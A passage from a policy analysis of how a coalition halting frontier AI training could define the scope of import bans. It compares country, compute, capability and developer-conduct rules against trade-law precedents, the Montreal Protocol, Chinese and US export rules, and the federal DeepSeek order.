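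Trager and colleagues designed their system to spread safety standards, not to stop frontier training. If it were applied to a halt, it would come close to testing whether a country had joined the treaty. A government that had not signed could still pass if it banned frontier training and could enforce the ban, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals exempted complying non-parties from its trade bans. The developer in case E would gain nothing, because its government has neither signed the treaty nor banned frontier training.

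Writing about American law, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating AI companies rather than models or uses. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve a medicine because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. An AI developer might let a rival steal a powerful algorithm, use a strong model only internally, or combine models that are less dangerous separately, and a rule that covered only individual models could miss all of this. The argument applies well to a halt, because the most dangerous project might never produce anything for sale.

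Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a way to decide which companies to supervise. Their example covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That threshold is far too high for a halt. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 hours of H100 time at 50% utilisation, which costs about $1.7 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Even with salaries and failed experiments, a laboratory could break the limit for a small fraction of $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach covers too little if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

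The coalition could instead require a certificate only from companies that own or rent more than 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller vendors would sign a short declaration naming the supplier of any model they used. Without a limit like this, the maker of the photo app in case C would have to admit inspectors to prove that it was not developing superintelligence.

### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a country to treat similar products from all other WTO members alike, with exceptions for measures that protect life or health, among other aims. Trager and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI imports are compatible with these rules in principle, provided that governments do not use them for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as disguised protectionism. The most instructive dispute over that condition is US–Shrimp, which concerned a US import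 ban meant to protect sea turtles.

In 1989 Congress barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that endanger sea turtles. American trawlers had to fit their nets with a turtle excluder device, a kind of trapdoor that lets turtles escape. For imports, US officials certified foreign governments, and they turned away shrimp from an uncertified country even if the boat that caught it had used the device. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

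In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the law but ruled against the way the United States applied it. In practice, American officials had required other governments to adopt essentially the US programme, whatever the conditions in their waters. They had excluded shrimp caught by approved methods solely because of where the boats were fishing. They had also negotiated seriously with only some countries, and had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt while others got four months.

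The United States kept the law and changed its guidelines. A government could now qualify with a different programme if it was comparably effective, and officials would admit individual shipments from countries that had not qualified if the shrimp had been caught with the device. Malaysia challenged the new version too, and the Appellate Body upheld it in October 2001.

A ban on all AI from non-member states would treat the halted developer in case E much as the American policy of 1998 treated the careful trawler. A conduct rule is closer to the version of that policy that survived. To follow that version fully, the coalition would need to accept different kinds of proof, such as moving chips to a member state when the home government refused inspectors. It would also need to offer negotiations to every outside government on similar terms.

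The shrimp rulings give a halt coalition less protection than this comparison suggests. The United States relied on an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, under which a measure need only relate to conservation. A coalition would probably rely on the exception for human life and health, which covers only "necessary" measures. According to Trager and colleagues, the WTO judges necessity by weighing the importance of the aim, how far the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing human extinction is important enough. A conduct rule restricts trade less than a country ban, but an opponent could propose the still narrower option of barring only frontier models. The coalition would reply that this leaves a racing developer free to earn money from everything else.

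The turtles also swam through American waters, and the Appellate Body relied on that connection without deciding how far a country may use trade restrictions to govern conduct abroad. A coalition could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, but the judges would have to accept a prediction that experts disagree about.

Chatbots and other hosted models are probably services, which fall under a separate WTO agreement. Under that agreement, how far a country must open its market depends on the sectors it listed, in many cases in the 1990s. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all. If it does, a 2005 case on online gambling is relevant. The United States lost partly because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. A coalition whose own firms still ran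 large models from before the treaty would face a similar complaint.

The security exceptions seem more generous because they allow a government to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but they apply only in listed circumstances. The most relevant of these is war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. It accepted Russia's claim because relations between the two countries had deteriorated so badly. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium qualified. The United States, which maintains that each country judges its own security, appealed, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

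Another exception covers action under a country's United Nations obligations to maintain peace and security. The Security Council could create such an obligation, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so a coalition that excluded either country could not expect one to pass.

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on a restriction on AI services, or on whether a private laboratory's research can amount to an emergency in international relations. Because the WTO has no working appeals body, a government outside the coalition that won its case might never get a binding result, and might retaliate instead. A conduct rule's legal advantage is therefore mostly diplomatic, because it gives the coalition a better answer to the charge of protectionism.

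### The five test cases

Suppose the coalition requires a certificate from every developer above the 16-chip limit and a supplier declaration from everyone else.

The frontier chatbot in case A is barred because its developer has not accepted a verified halt. Officials do not need a compute estimate or a test score to apply the ban, and the developer can regain access to the market by accepting one.

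This rule also bars the translation model in case B. Users lose a harmless product, as they would under a country rule, but here the company can end the ban by accepting a verified halt, without waiting for its government.

Whether the photo app in case C is allowed depends on who supplies its model. The app is allowed if the supplier is in a member state, holds a certificate or is too small to need one. If the supplier is still racing, the vendor has to replace the model or leave the market. Replacing a small photo model should be fairly easy, and the racing supplier would lose a customer outside the coalition as well as those inside it.

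Whether the ban covers Case D, the adapted open-weight model, depends on whether it applies only to what racing developers sell or to everything they make. The member-state firm that hosts the model is already bound by the halt and may pay the original developer nothing, so a ban on sales would admit the model. A ban on everything racing developers make would bar it, which would mostly hurt the member-state firm. Neither outcome depends on whether the model is dangerous. The narrower ban fits the aim of changing the developer's behaviour, although a developer could exploit it by giving away weights and earning money from them in some other way.

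Unlike the other rules so far, this one guarantees that the developer in case E is admitted. But the developer's certificate would also cover its old frontier models, however capable they were. A company could race to build a model stronger than anything in the coalition, then sign the obligation and sell that model legally. The coalition could prevent this by excluding any model that the company trained with more than 10^24 FLOP after the treaty took effect, but officials would then need to know the model's training compute and date as well as the developer's conduct.

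## Rules that combine several criteria, and the Montreal Protocol precedent

A rule that relies on country, compute, capability or conduct alone leaves a gap. The remaining position is that a coalition should combine criteria, either by applying several tests together or by banning broadly and exempting whatever it has no reason to exclude.

### "And", "or" and the burden of proof

Suppose outside developers offer 100 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones. A compute test catches 80 of the dangerous models and wrongly bars 50 harmless ones. A capability test catches 90 and wrongly bars 20. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

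| Rule | Dangerous models barred (of 100) | Harmless models barred (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 80 | 50 |
| Capability test alone | 90 | 20 |
| Bar if a model fails both ("and") | 72 | 1 |
| Bar if a model fails either ("or") | 98 | 69 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. An "and" rule, which bans only products that meet every test, spares more harmless products but misses more dangerous ones than an "or" rule, which bans products that meet any test. Real tests also tend to miss different models. Distillation can get a model past a compute count but not a skills test, while a hosted model that hides its abilities can get past a skills test but not an honest compute record. As a result, an "or" rule misses fewer dangerous products than the table shows, and an "and" rule misses more.

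A drafter can also write a rule that combines several criteria as a broad ban with exemptions. Barring models that are both large and dangerous is logically the same as barring all models except those that are small or harmless. The practical difference is who has the burden of proof. If officials have to show that a model is large and dangerous, a model with missing records gets in. A default ban keeps that model out unless the seller can show that it qualifies for an exemption.

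Inside an exemption, "and" has the opposite effect, because each extra condition narrows the exemption and so broadens the ban. The American government uses this form for some chip exports to China. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires exporters to meet all of the listed conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to American users, and the final recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users.

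### The Montreal Protocol's trade provisions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with a phased ban on trade with countries that have not joined. Its members agreed to cut and later end their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning fluids. Article 4 sets out the trade measures in three steps, from narrow to broad.

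| Step | What the parties did | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The controlled substances | Banned imports from non-parties from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993 | The model itself |
| Products containing them | Agreed a list in June 1991 and banned imports from May 1993 | Software or devices with an outside model inside |
| Products made with them but not containing them | Decided in November 1993 that a ban was not feasible | Code, text or designs that an outside model wrote |

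The 1987 text required only developing-country parties to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties. The 1990 London amendment extended the duty to every party. Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies or credit for them, except for technology that reduced emissions.

For the second step, the parties wrote an annex naming six groups of products, including car air conditioners, refrigerators, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. It left out medical aerosols and goods that people carried as personal or household effects. A party that formally objected to the annex did not have to apply it.

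The third step would have mattered most to electronics. Factories cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that then evaporated, so a customs officer could tell little from a finished radio about how it was made. The treaty required the parties to determine whether a ban on such goods was feasible, and at their 1993 meeting in Bangkok they concluded that it was not feasible at that stage.

Paragraph 8 exempts a non-party if it has submitted data to prove its compliance with the controls, including those on trade, and a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully. In November 1992 the parties applied the exemption to Colombia, which joined the following year. They also provisionally exempted other non-parties that declared their compliance and submitted supporting data by the end of March 1993.

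Under paragraph 9, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance. A halt regime that lowered its limits over time could copy this rule by treating a member that refused a lower limit as a non-party for models above that limit.

### What the trade provisions did for membership

The Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that its trade provisions were central to achieving this membership. If factories could move to countries outside the treaty and ship CFCs back, members would pay for cuts that achieved nothing. Members therefore benefited from refusing the imports, which made their threat to do so believable. In Barrett's account, the provisions worked by changing what each government expected the others to do, and members hardly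 needed to use them once nearly every country had joined.

As a simplified example, suppose a country's industry earns 100 units from exports, spread across the world in proportion to market size, and joining would cost the country 40. If members make up 30% of the world market, staying out costs 30 and the country stays out. If they make up 50%, staying out costs 50 and it joins. Its joining enlarges the members' market, so the next country would lose more by staying out. The Protocol avoided a weak start by taking effect only when at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. The middle-powers agreement on AI would start at 20% of world GDP. By the same arithmetic, a government outside it would then join only if the halt cost less than 20, and for a state with frontier laboratories it would probably cost far more.

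Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, considered the trade provisions to be in effect the treaty's only enforcement mechanism. No government ever challenged them in a trade dispute.

Others doubt how much the provisions achieved. China and India stayed out when the import ban began in 1990. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, so they may have joined more because of the fund than because of the ban. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts in CFC emissions were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily, and that the treaty largely formalized those cuts. Elizabeth DeSombre, a political scientist, has stressed that the case was unusual because a few companies made most of the chemicals and the largest could profit from selling the substitutes.

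The first two doubts weaken Barrett's explanation but do not refute it. A fund and a trade ban can work together, and voluntary early cuts do not explain why almost every country eventually joined. The third doubt is more serious for AI, because nobody is selling a substitute for superintelligence that would leave frontier companies as well off.

### Where the parallel with AI breaks

The Protocol's first step depended on the fact that a given CFC is the same molecule whoever makes it, and a laboratory can identify it in a sample. Officials cannot determine a model's training history from its weights, and people can use a hosted model without its weights ever entering the country. A ban on new imports would also leave downloaded models working indefinitely, whereas existing stocks of CFCs run out.

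The second step seems to fit AI better. The American rule on connected cars already bans vehicles because of the software inside them. But unlike a refrigerator, which holds its refrigerant, an app may send each request to a model over the internet. The coalition would have to decide whether such an app "contains" the model. If it said no, the photo-editing app in case C could escape the ban by moving its model to a server abroad.

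The third step fails for AI for much the same reason it failed for circuit boards, and more completely. A model leaves no residue in the code it writes, and a programmer can edit that code until no one can tell who wrote which line. A rule against AI-written products would also cover much of what companies everywhere now make.

The treaties differ more deeply in what each has to prevent. Each tonne of CFCs did a little damage, so the Protocol worked tolerably while a few states stayed out, whereas a single project could make a halt fail. The original parties produced most of the world's CFCs, and from 1993 they withheld supplies from non-parties that needed refrigerants. A coalition that included the United States could withhold chips in the same way, but a coalition of middle powers would have fewer such supplies to withhold.

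### China's draft export catalogue

Two recent rules combine several criteria for AI. A coalition could borrow their tests, although both rules control what leaves a country or its suppliers rather than what enters, and neither aims at a halt.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), includes 23 additions in AI, of which six would be prohibitions and 17 restrictions.

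The restriction on large models covers weights, key checkpoints, source code and training methods. It applies to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or has globally leading ability, meaning a place in the world's top ten.

Accounts differ on how the tests combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models that are trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for sensitive information, and also pass the size or ranking test. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats compute, parameters and ability as alternatives, and important data as a separate ground for control. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that spent three days on the draft, also says that any one of the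 three is enough. The tests are therefore almost certainly alternatives.

ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that the largest were at about 2×10^25. A rule that joined the three tests with "and" would therefore have caught no released model, whereas with "or" the parameter test alone catches four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

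A model can have many parameters but need relatively little training compute if it uses a design called mixture of experts, as many Chinese models do, which activates only a small part of the network for each token. Another of the four is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with about 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the six-operations formula gives about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the compute threshold. But developers choose the number of parameters, and ChinaTalk points out that they could stay just under two trillion.

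The ranking test is the vaguest. A model can qualify by its overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no ranking body. A cheap, popular model of modest ability might therefore count as a world leader. When "or" joins the criteria, one vague test can widen the whole rule, because officials can use it to cover a model that the exact tests don't.

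The draft's exceptions mostly require every condition to be met. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model trained on important data is exempt from that control if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the data did not substantially improve core research ability in the field, the developer took safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. A separate exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain.

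MOFCOM explained the remaining limits in answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Companies may offer even restricted models abroad through apps, websites and programming interfaces without an export licence. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a model that runs in the company's own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. China's ministries also left products made with the controlled technologies out of the catalogue, the same limit that the parties in Bangkok set.

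Exempting online access makes sense for an exporter that wants to keep its weights and methods secret, since users of a website receive neither. The same exemption would defeat an import ban, because the frontier chatbot in case A is an online service.

New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, and the rule would not cover weights that are already public. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cited in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), says it is unclear what the promised immediate clearance would mean in practice. The ministry also promises easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which adds a form of membership test to a rule otherwise based on products.

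Consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the entries as proposals, and the announcement gives no date for the final version. But since 16 October companies have already had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### The American chip-access rule

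The American rule of November 2026 relies mainly on "and". BIS (2026), the bureau that also wrote the connected-car rule, presents it as a way to stop companies avoiding chip export controls by renting computers in other countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out, a supplier needs a licence if all of the following are true:

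- The supplier knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides computing to or for a restricted company.
- That company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
- The computing provided exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that takes account of number precision. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones.

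The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. It also cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

The combination leaves a gap that a halt regime could not accept. The American rule limits how much computing a company can use at once, but not the total over time. At 50% utilisation, 750 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 31 days, so a Chinese company renting just under the limit could still reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models almost every month.

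Other features of the rule stop companies from getting around one criterion. The rule covers an intermediary that trains models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) notes. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies after receiving its chips needs authorisation at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that a covered American chip still counts when it is inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the product. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's second step, with the chip in place of the refrigerant.

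The rule also adds a test of destination, which can trigger the licence requirement on its own. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates as places where advanced chips now need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, with exceptions for certain American-related or preapproved companies. The same rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so that control's wide origin test is no longer in the regulations.

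The exemption for recommender systems depends on use, which makes it generous but hard to police, because chips used to recommend videos can also train a chatbot. An import ban that exempted "translation" or "customer service" would face the same problem with general-purpose models, because a customer can use the same model for something else.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) also notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and that the agency had supported a bill to extend its authority. Members of a coalition might face a similar legal difficulty if their import laws, mostly written for goods, do not cover a chatbot on a foreign server.

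### Narrow first or broad first

A combined rule can also add its criteria over time. The Montreal Protocol started with a short list of chemicals and moved towards finished goods, with deadlines that companies knew in advance. Its parties took the same approach in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to control a newer group of refrigerants but to start banning trade with countries outside the agreement only in 2033.

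A halt coalition that started narrowly would first bar models above a compute or capability threshold. It would later extend the ban to everything sold by developers without a certificate, and then to products that contain those developers' models. Officials could begin with the few companies that make frontier models, and set up registers and train inspectors before the ban widens. Interim registration could come even earlier, as in China, where ChinaTalk thinks the ministry is using it to collect data for its final decisions.

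The later steps may never come. Under the Protocol, members had to agree on the list of products and then decide that the third step was feasible, and if they chose not to act, nothing changed. Racing developers would also have years to replace large models with small distilled ones. A coalition could reduce both risks by writing the broader bans into the treaty with fixed dates, so that they take effect unless members vote to stop them.

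Starting broadly means barring all AI from non-member states on the first day, then adding exemptions for small models, certified developers and harmless uses. Pressure on outsiders would be strongest at the start, when they still have time to change course. But members would lose the most software while the coalition was smallest, which could discourage others from joining. A developer that had already halted would lose its customers until inspectors had processed its paperwork. Domestic firms that gained from keeping competitors out would also lobby against new exemptions.

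### The five test cases

The table is based on three tests, with no exception for older models. A model fails if its developer is outside the coalition and has no certificate, if its training used more than 10^24 FLOP, or if it exceeds a capability threshold. In the narrow-first version, the compute and capability tests apply immediately and the developer test applies later.

| Case | Fails all tests ("and") | Fails any test ("or") | Narrow first | Broad first |
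|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frontier chatbot | Barred | Barred | Barred from the start | Barred |
| B: small translation model | Admitted | Barred | Admitted until the ban covers whole developers | Barred unless small models get an exemption |
| C: photo-editing app | Admitted | Depends on the model's supplier | Admitted until the ban covers products with models inside | Barred until the vendor shows an acceptable supplier |
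| D: adapted open-weight model | Admitted | Barred | Barred from the start | Depends on whether the original developer's location counts |
| E: halted outside developer | Admitted, including old frontier models | New models admitted, old frontier models barred | Same as "or" | Barred until certified |

The "and" rule fails in a variant of case A where the developer distils its chatbot into a model trained with under 10^24 FLOP. The product fails the developer test and perhaps the capability test, but it is allowed in because it passes the compute test. A racing laboratory could therefore avoid the ban by passing only the weakest of the three tests. An "or" rule bars the distilled model even if testers underestimate its capability, because its developer has no certificate.

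Combining criteria cannot settle the disagreement over case B between governments that mainly want safety and those that mainly want leverage, though introducing the rules in phases can postpone it.

The drawback of an "or" rule is clearest in case D, where the model probably poses little danger but fails the compute test. The coalition could avoid this problem by using compute only to decide which models to test, as most defenders of compute thresholds recommend. It would then bar any model above the capability threshold and everything an uncertified developer sells. The adapted model would be allowed in if it passed its test, and the distilled chatbot would stay out.

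The same mixed rule handles case E better than a certificate alone. The halted developer could sell its translation tools and its new small models as soon as it had a certificate, but its old frontier models would still have to pass the capability test.

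## What officials would have to know to enforce each scope

Whether the mixed rule covers a product depends on who made the model inside it, how much computation was used to train that model, and how well it performs. Someone has to establish these facts before a cloud company or a hospital's purchasing department can tell whether the ban covers what it is about to host or buy. The scope rules differ a good deal in how hard it would be to establish the facts they depend on.

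### The fact each rule depends on

| Scope rule | Fact needed | Who has it | Cost of a check | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the seller | Headquarters and control | Company registers, shareholders | Minutes for a famous company, weeks if ownership is in dispute | Missing outside models inside members' products |
| Country of the base model | Which model the developer started from | The developer, sometimes only its supplier | One question if the answer is honest, otherwise an audit | Missing adapted models |
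| Training compute | Total operations, including those behind any base model | The developer of every model in the chain | Little if the developers have published figures, otherwise an inspection of training records | Missing understated totals |
| Capability | Test scores | Nobody, until someone runs the tests | About a month for a full assessment | Missing abilities that are hidden or that users add later |
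| Developer conduct | The developer's name and whether it has a certificate | The coalition's public list | Seconds for the buyer, permanent inspections for the coalition | Missing hidden sites, or catching halted developers that are still waiting for inspectors |

The one-month figure is roughly how long CAISI took to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the model came out. The other estimates of what each check requires are rough judgements. In the table, officials admit a product when they lack the fact that the rule depends on, so most of the errors are misses. If officials refused such products instead, the compute rule in particular would block many harmless ones whose makers kept no compute records.

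Every rule except the capability rule is harder to apply to a model adapted from an existing one. To apply an origin rule based on the base model, officials must identify that model. For a rule based on cumulative compute, they must also find out how much compute was used to train it, which possibly only its developer knows. For a conduct rule that covers everything a racing developer makes, they must identify the base model and then check the list of certificates. Testers applying a capability rule can score the finished product without knowing where it came from.

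How hard it is to learn these facts also depends on how the model reaches its users.

### Hosted services

An outside developer that sells its own chatbot has to tell customers where to find it, so officials can list its websites and apps. Network operators can then block them, and payment companies can refuse to process subscriptions. Officials and companies could take all these steps against the frontier chatbot in case A without measuring anything about the model.

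American agencies tried a small version of this in early 2025. According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, the Department of Agriculture has blocked DeepSeek since 28 January with a Microsoft security product that also blocks other public AI sites Microsoft rates as risky. By June the department had recorded one attempt to reach the site. The Transportation Department blocked DeepSeek on 30 January but at first had trouble finding all of its web addresses. The Pentagon acted after some of its employees had used DeepSeek.

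These agencies were protecting devices and networks they own, whereas a member state does not own its citizens' phones. Agriculture's count also leaves out anyone who opened DeepSeek on a personal device. More people would get around a national block, mostly private users who disguise their location. Companies would find the block harder to ignore because they need invoices and contracts.

Blocking a website works the same way under a country rule and a conduct rule, because both identify their targets by developer. Blocking is less useful under a compute or capability rule, because the provider can change the model behind an address without anyone noticing.

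A reseller in a member state can hide a foreign developer from its customers by passing their requests abroad and showing them only its own brand. The reseller's network records would show the foreign address, so an inspector with access to them could find the connection quickly, but a customer could not. Asking a chatbot which model it is proves little, because a model trained on another's outputs sometimes gives that other model's name.

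### Open weights already copied

No foreign seller takes part when a firm downloads open weights, so officials have to identify the file itself. They can easily recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single number in a file produces a different one. A cloud company that offers a menu of models could easily check the hashes of its files against a list of banned ones.

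The method fails once somebody adapts the model. An expert who has both files can usually still spot the relationship, because ordinary further training leaves most of the weights close to their old values and seldom changes the model's internal layout or vocabulary. This comparison doesn't work on a distilled model, which has new weights. The cloud company may also have no file to compare, because a customer who rents bare servers can load an encrypted model, and the host can then see little beyond how heavily the chips are being used.

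For open weights, a capability rule requires the least investigation, because officials could test the adapted model in case D even if the firm had not been honest about the original model. Under a compute rule, they could use the original developer's published compute figures, if there are any. Under a country or conduct rule, they would have to prove that the firm's model was adapted from the original.

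A ban on use would also cover private copies, which nobody registers. The American government has not tried to reach those through its procurement orders. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2020), such orders do not require anyone outside the government to remove a product, except the federal prime contractors and subcontractors they apply to.

### The federal DeepSeek order

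The US order against DeepSeek is the most serious attempt so far to find a foreign model inside other companies' products. By most accounts, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The department published it in the Federal Register on 20 October.

The DHS order on DeepSeek is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows officials to exclude a named supplier from federal procurement after a review by an interagency council. The notice, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They must also remove from their systems the companies' own products and "third-party products and services developed using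 DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems.

The words "developed using" plainly cover a document tool that runs DeepSeek's weights. They might also cover a model distilled from DeepSeek's answers, or an ordinary program whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Covering such programs would raise the same problem as the third step of the Montreal Protocol, which the parties abandoned because the finished goods showed no trace of the chemical.

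Mullin argued mainly that DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it. He added that the models might contain malware. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, says in Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026) that the third-party clause is the harder part, because a product built on DeepSeek would send an employee's questions through the same infrastructure without the employee knowing. This happens only if the product calls DeepSeek's own service, because a vendor that runs downloaded weights on American servers sends nothing to China.

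The department encourages agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks until they have removed everything. Monitoring would expose a tool that contacts DeepSeek's servers but miss one that runs the weights locally. To find the second kind, an agency has to ask its suppliers.

Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that federal contract rules require civilian contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used any covered product. They must report any they identify within three business days. Mayer Brown (2026) adds that contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months, and that the duty passes down to every subcontractor.

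The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the contractor already has, and it does not require an audit. If a subcontractor did not disclose its base model, the contractor could therefore search its own files, find nothing and still comply fully. That gap may be acceptable for a ban meant to prevent data leaks, but a halt coalition that used the same standard would rely on the honesty of whoever chose the model.

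Contractors also face several definitions. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, which define the covered products differently. The civilian order is broader because it extends to products developed using DeepSeek. A company that sells the same software to a civilian department and to the military might have to report it to only one of them. If each member of a coalition wrote its own definition, suppliers would face the same problem across dozens of countries.

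According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the department made the order public on 19 October, a day before the Federal Register printed it and 87 days after it took effect. Agencies had 60 days from its issue to request an exception, so if that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September. A vendor that learned of the order from the Federal Register would have been four weeks too late to ask its customer to request one. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may help agencies that lack the technical skill to comply. No agency appears to have published how many products it found.

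The earlier evidence is thin. When DeepSeek first became popular, White House staff informally asked several agencies whether anyone was using it, and a former official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it. There may have been little to find, or agencies may not have known what their suppliers had installed.

A September 2026 episode suggests how such a model can go unnoticed. *US government website used AI search tool from China*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes a search tool on the Federal Register's website that ran on Alibaba's Qwen. The tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it on social media. Reuters used screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code to confirm that it had existed, but could not establish when the National Archives had installed it. Using it broke no order, since Mullin's covers only DeepSeek,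 and the documents it searched were public. But the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying American models the week before the tool disappeared.

Democratic senator Mark Warner said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's systems for computers that Alibaba controlled. That is the right question about espionage, but the answer would be of little use to a halt coalition, because a racing developer's model is just as capable on a domestic server.

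### How Composer 2's origin became known

The best-documented case of a foreign model inside a domestic product came to light by accident. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere released Composer 2, a model for its coding assistant, Cursor. Users noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi models and pressed the company for an explanation. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reported that the company then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

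Each scope rule would have needed something different here:

- Under a rule based on the seller's country, Composer 2 is American and officials need to know nothing more.
- Under a base-model rule it is Chinese, but until March only Cursor and perhaps its suppliers could have told an official so.
- Under a compute rule, Cursor's figures imply a total of four times Kimi K2.5's own compute. The product exceeds the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP if the base took more than 2.5×10^23, and Moonshot has that number.
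- Under a capability rule, testers could have scored Composer 2 through Cursor's product before anybody knew about Kimi, although they would have had to trust Cursor not to change it afterwards.

A lawyer could also dispute whether Composer 2 is still Moonshot's model. EU law starts to treat a company that modifies a model as its provider when the modification uses a third of the original model's compute. If the base supplied a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot had, which is nine times that threshold. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, kept the Kimi base, with 85% of the compute budget going to Cursor's own training.

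Composer 2.5 runs only inside Cursor and has no separate API. The company has not published the model's weights, so an independent researcher could not compare them with Kimi's. The March disclosure depended on a stray reference that a more careful company would have removed, and nobody can tell from this one case how many others went undisclosed.

Longer supply chains make officials less likely to discover a model's origin. In case C, the photo app's supplier may itself have adapted someone else's model. If each company passed on the correct origin 90% of the time, officials would learn the true origin of 81% of products after two links and about 66% after four. The 90% is an assumption, and no one has measured the real figure.

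### A duty to disclose

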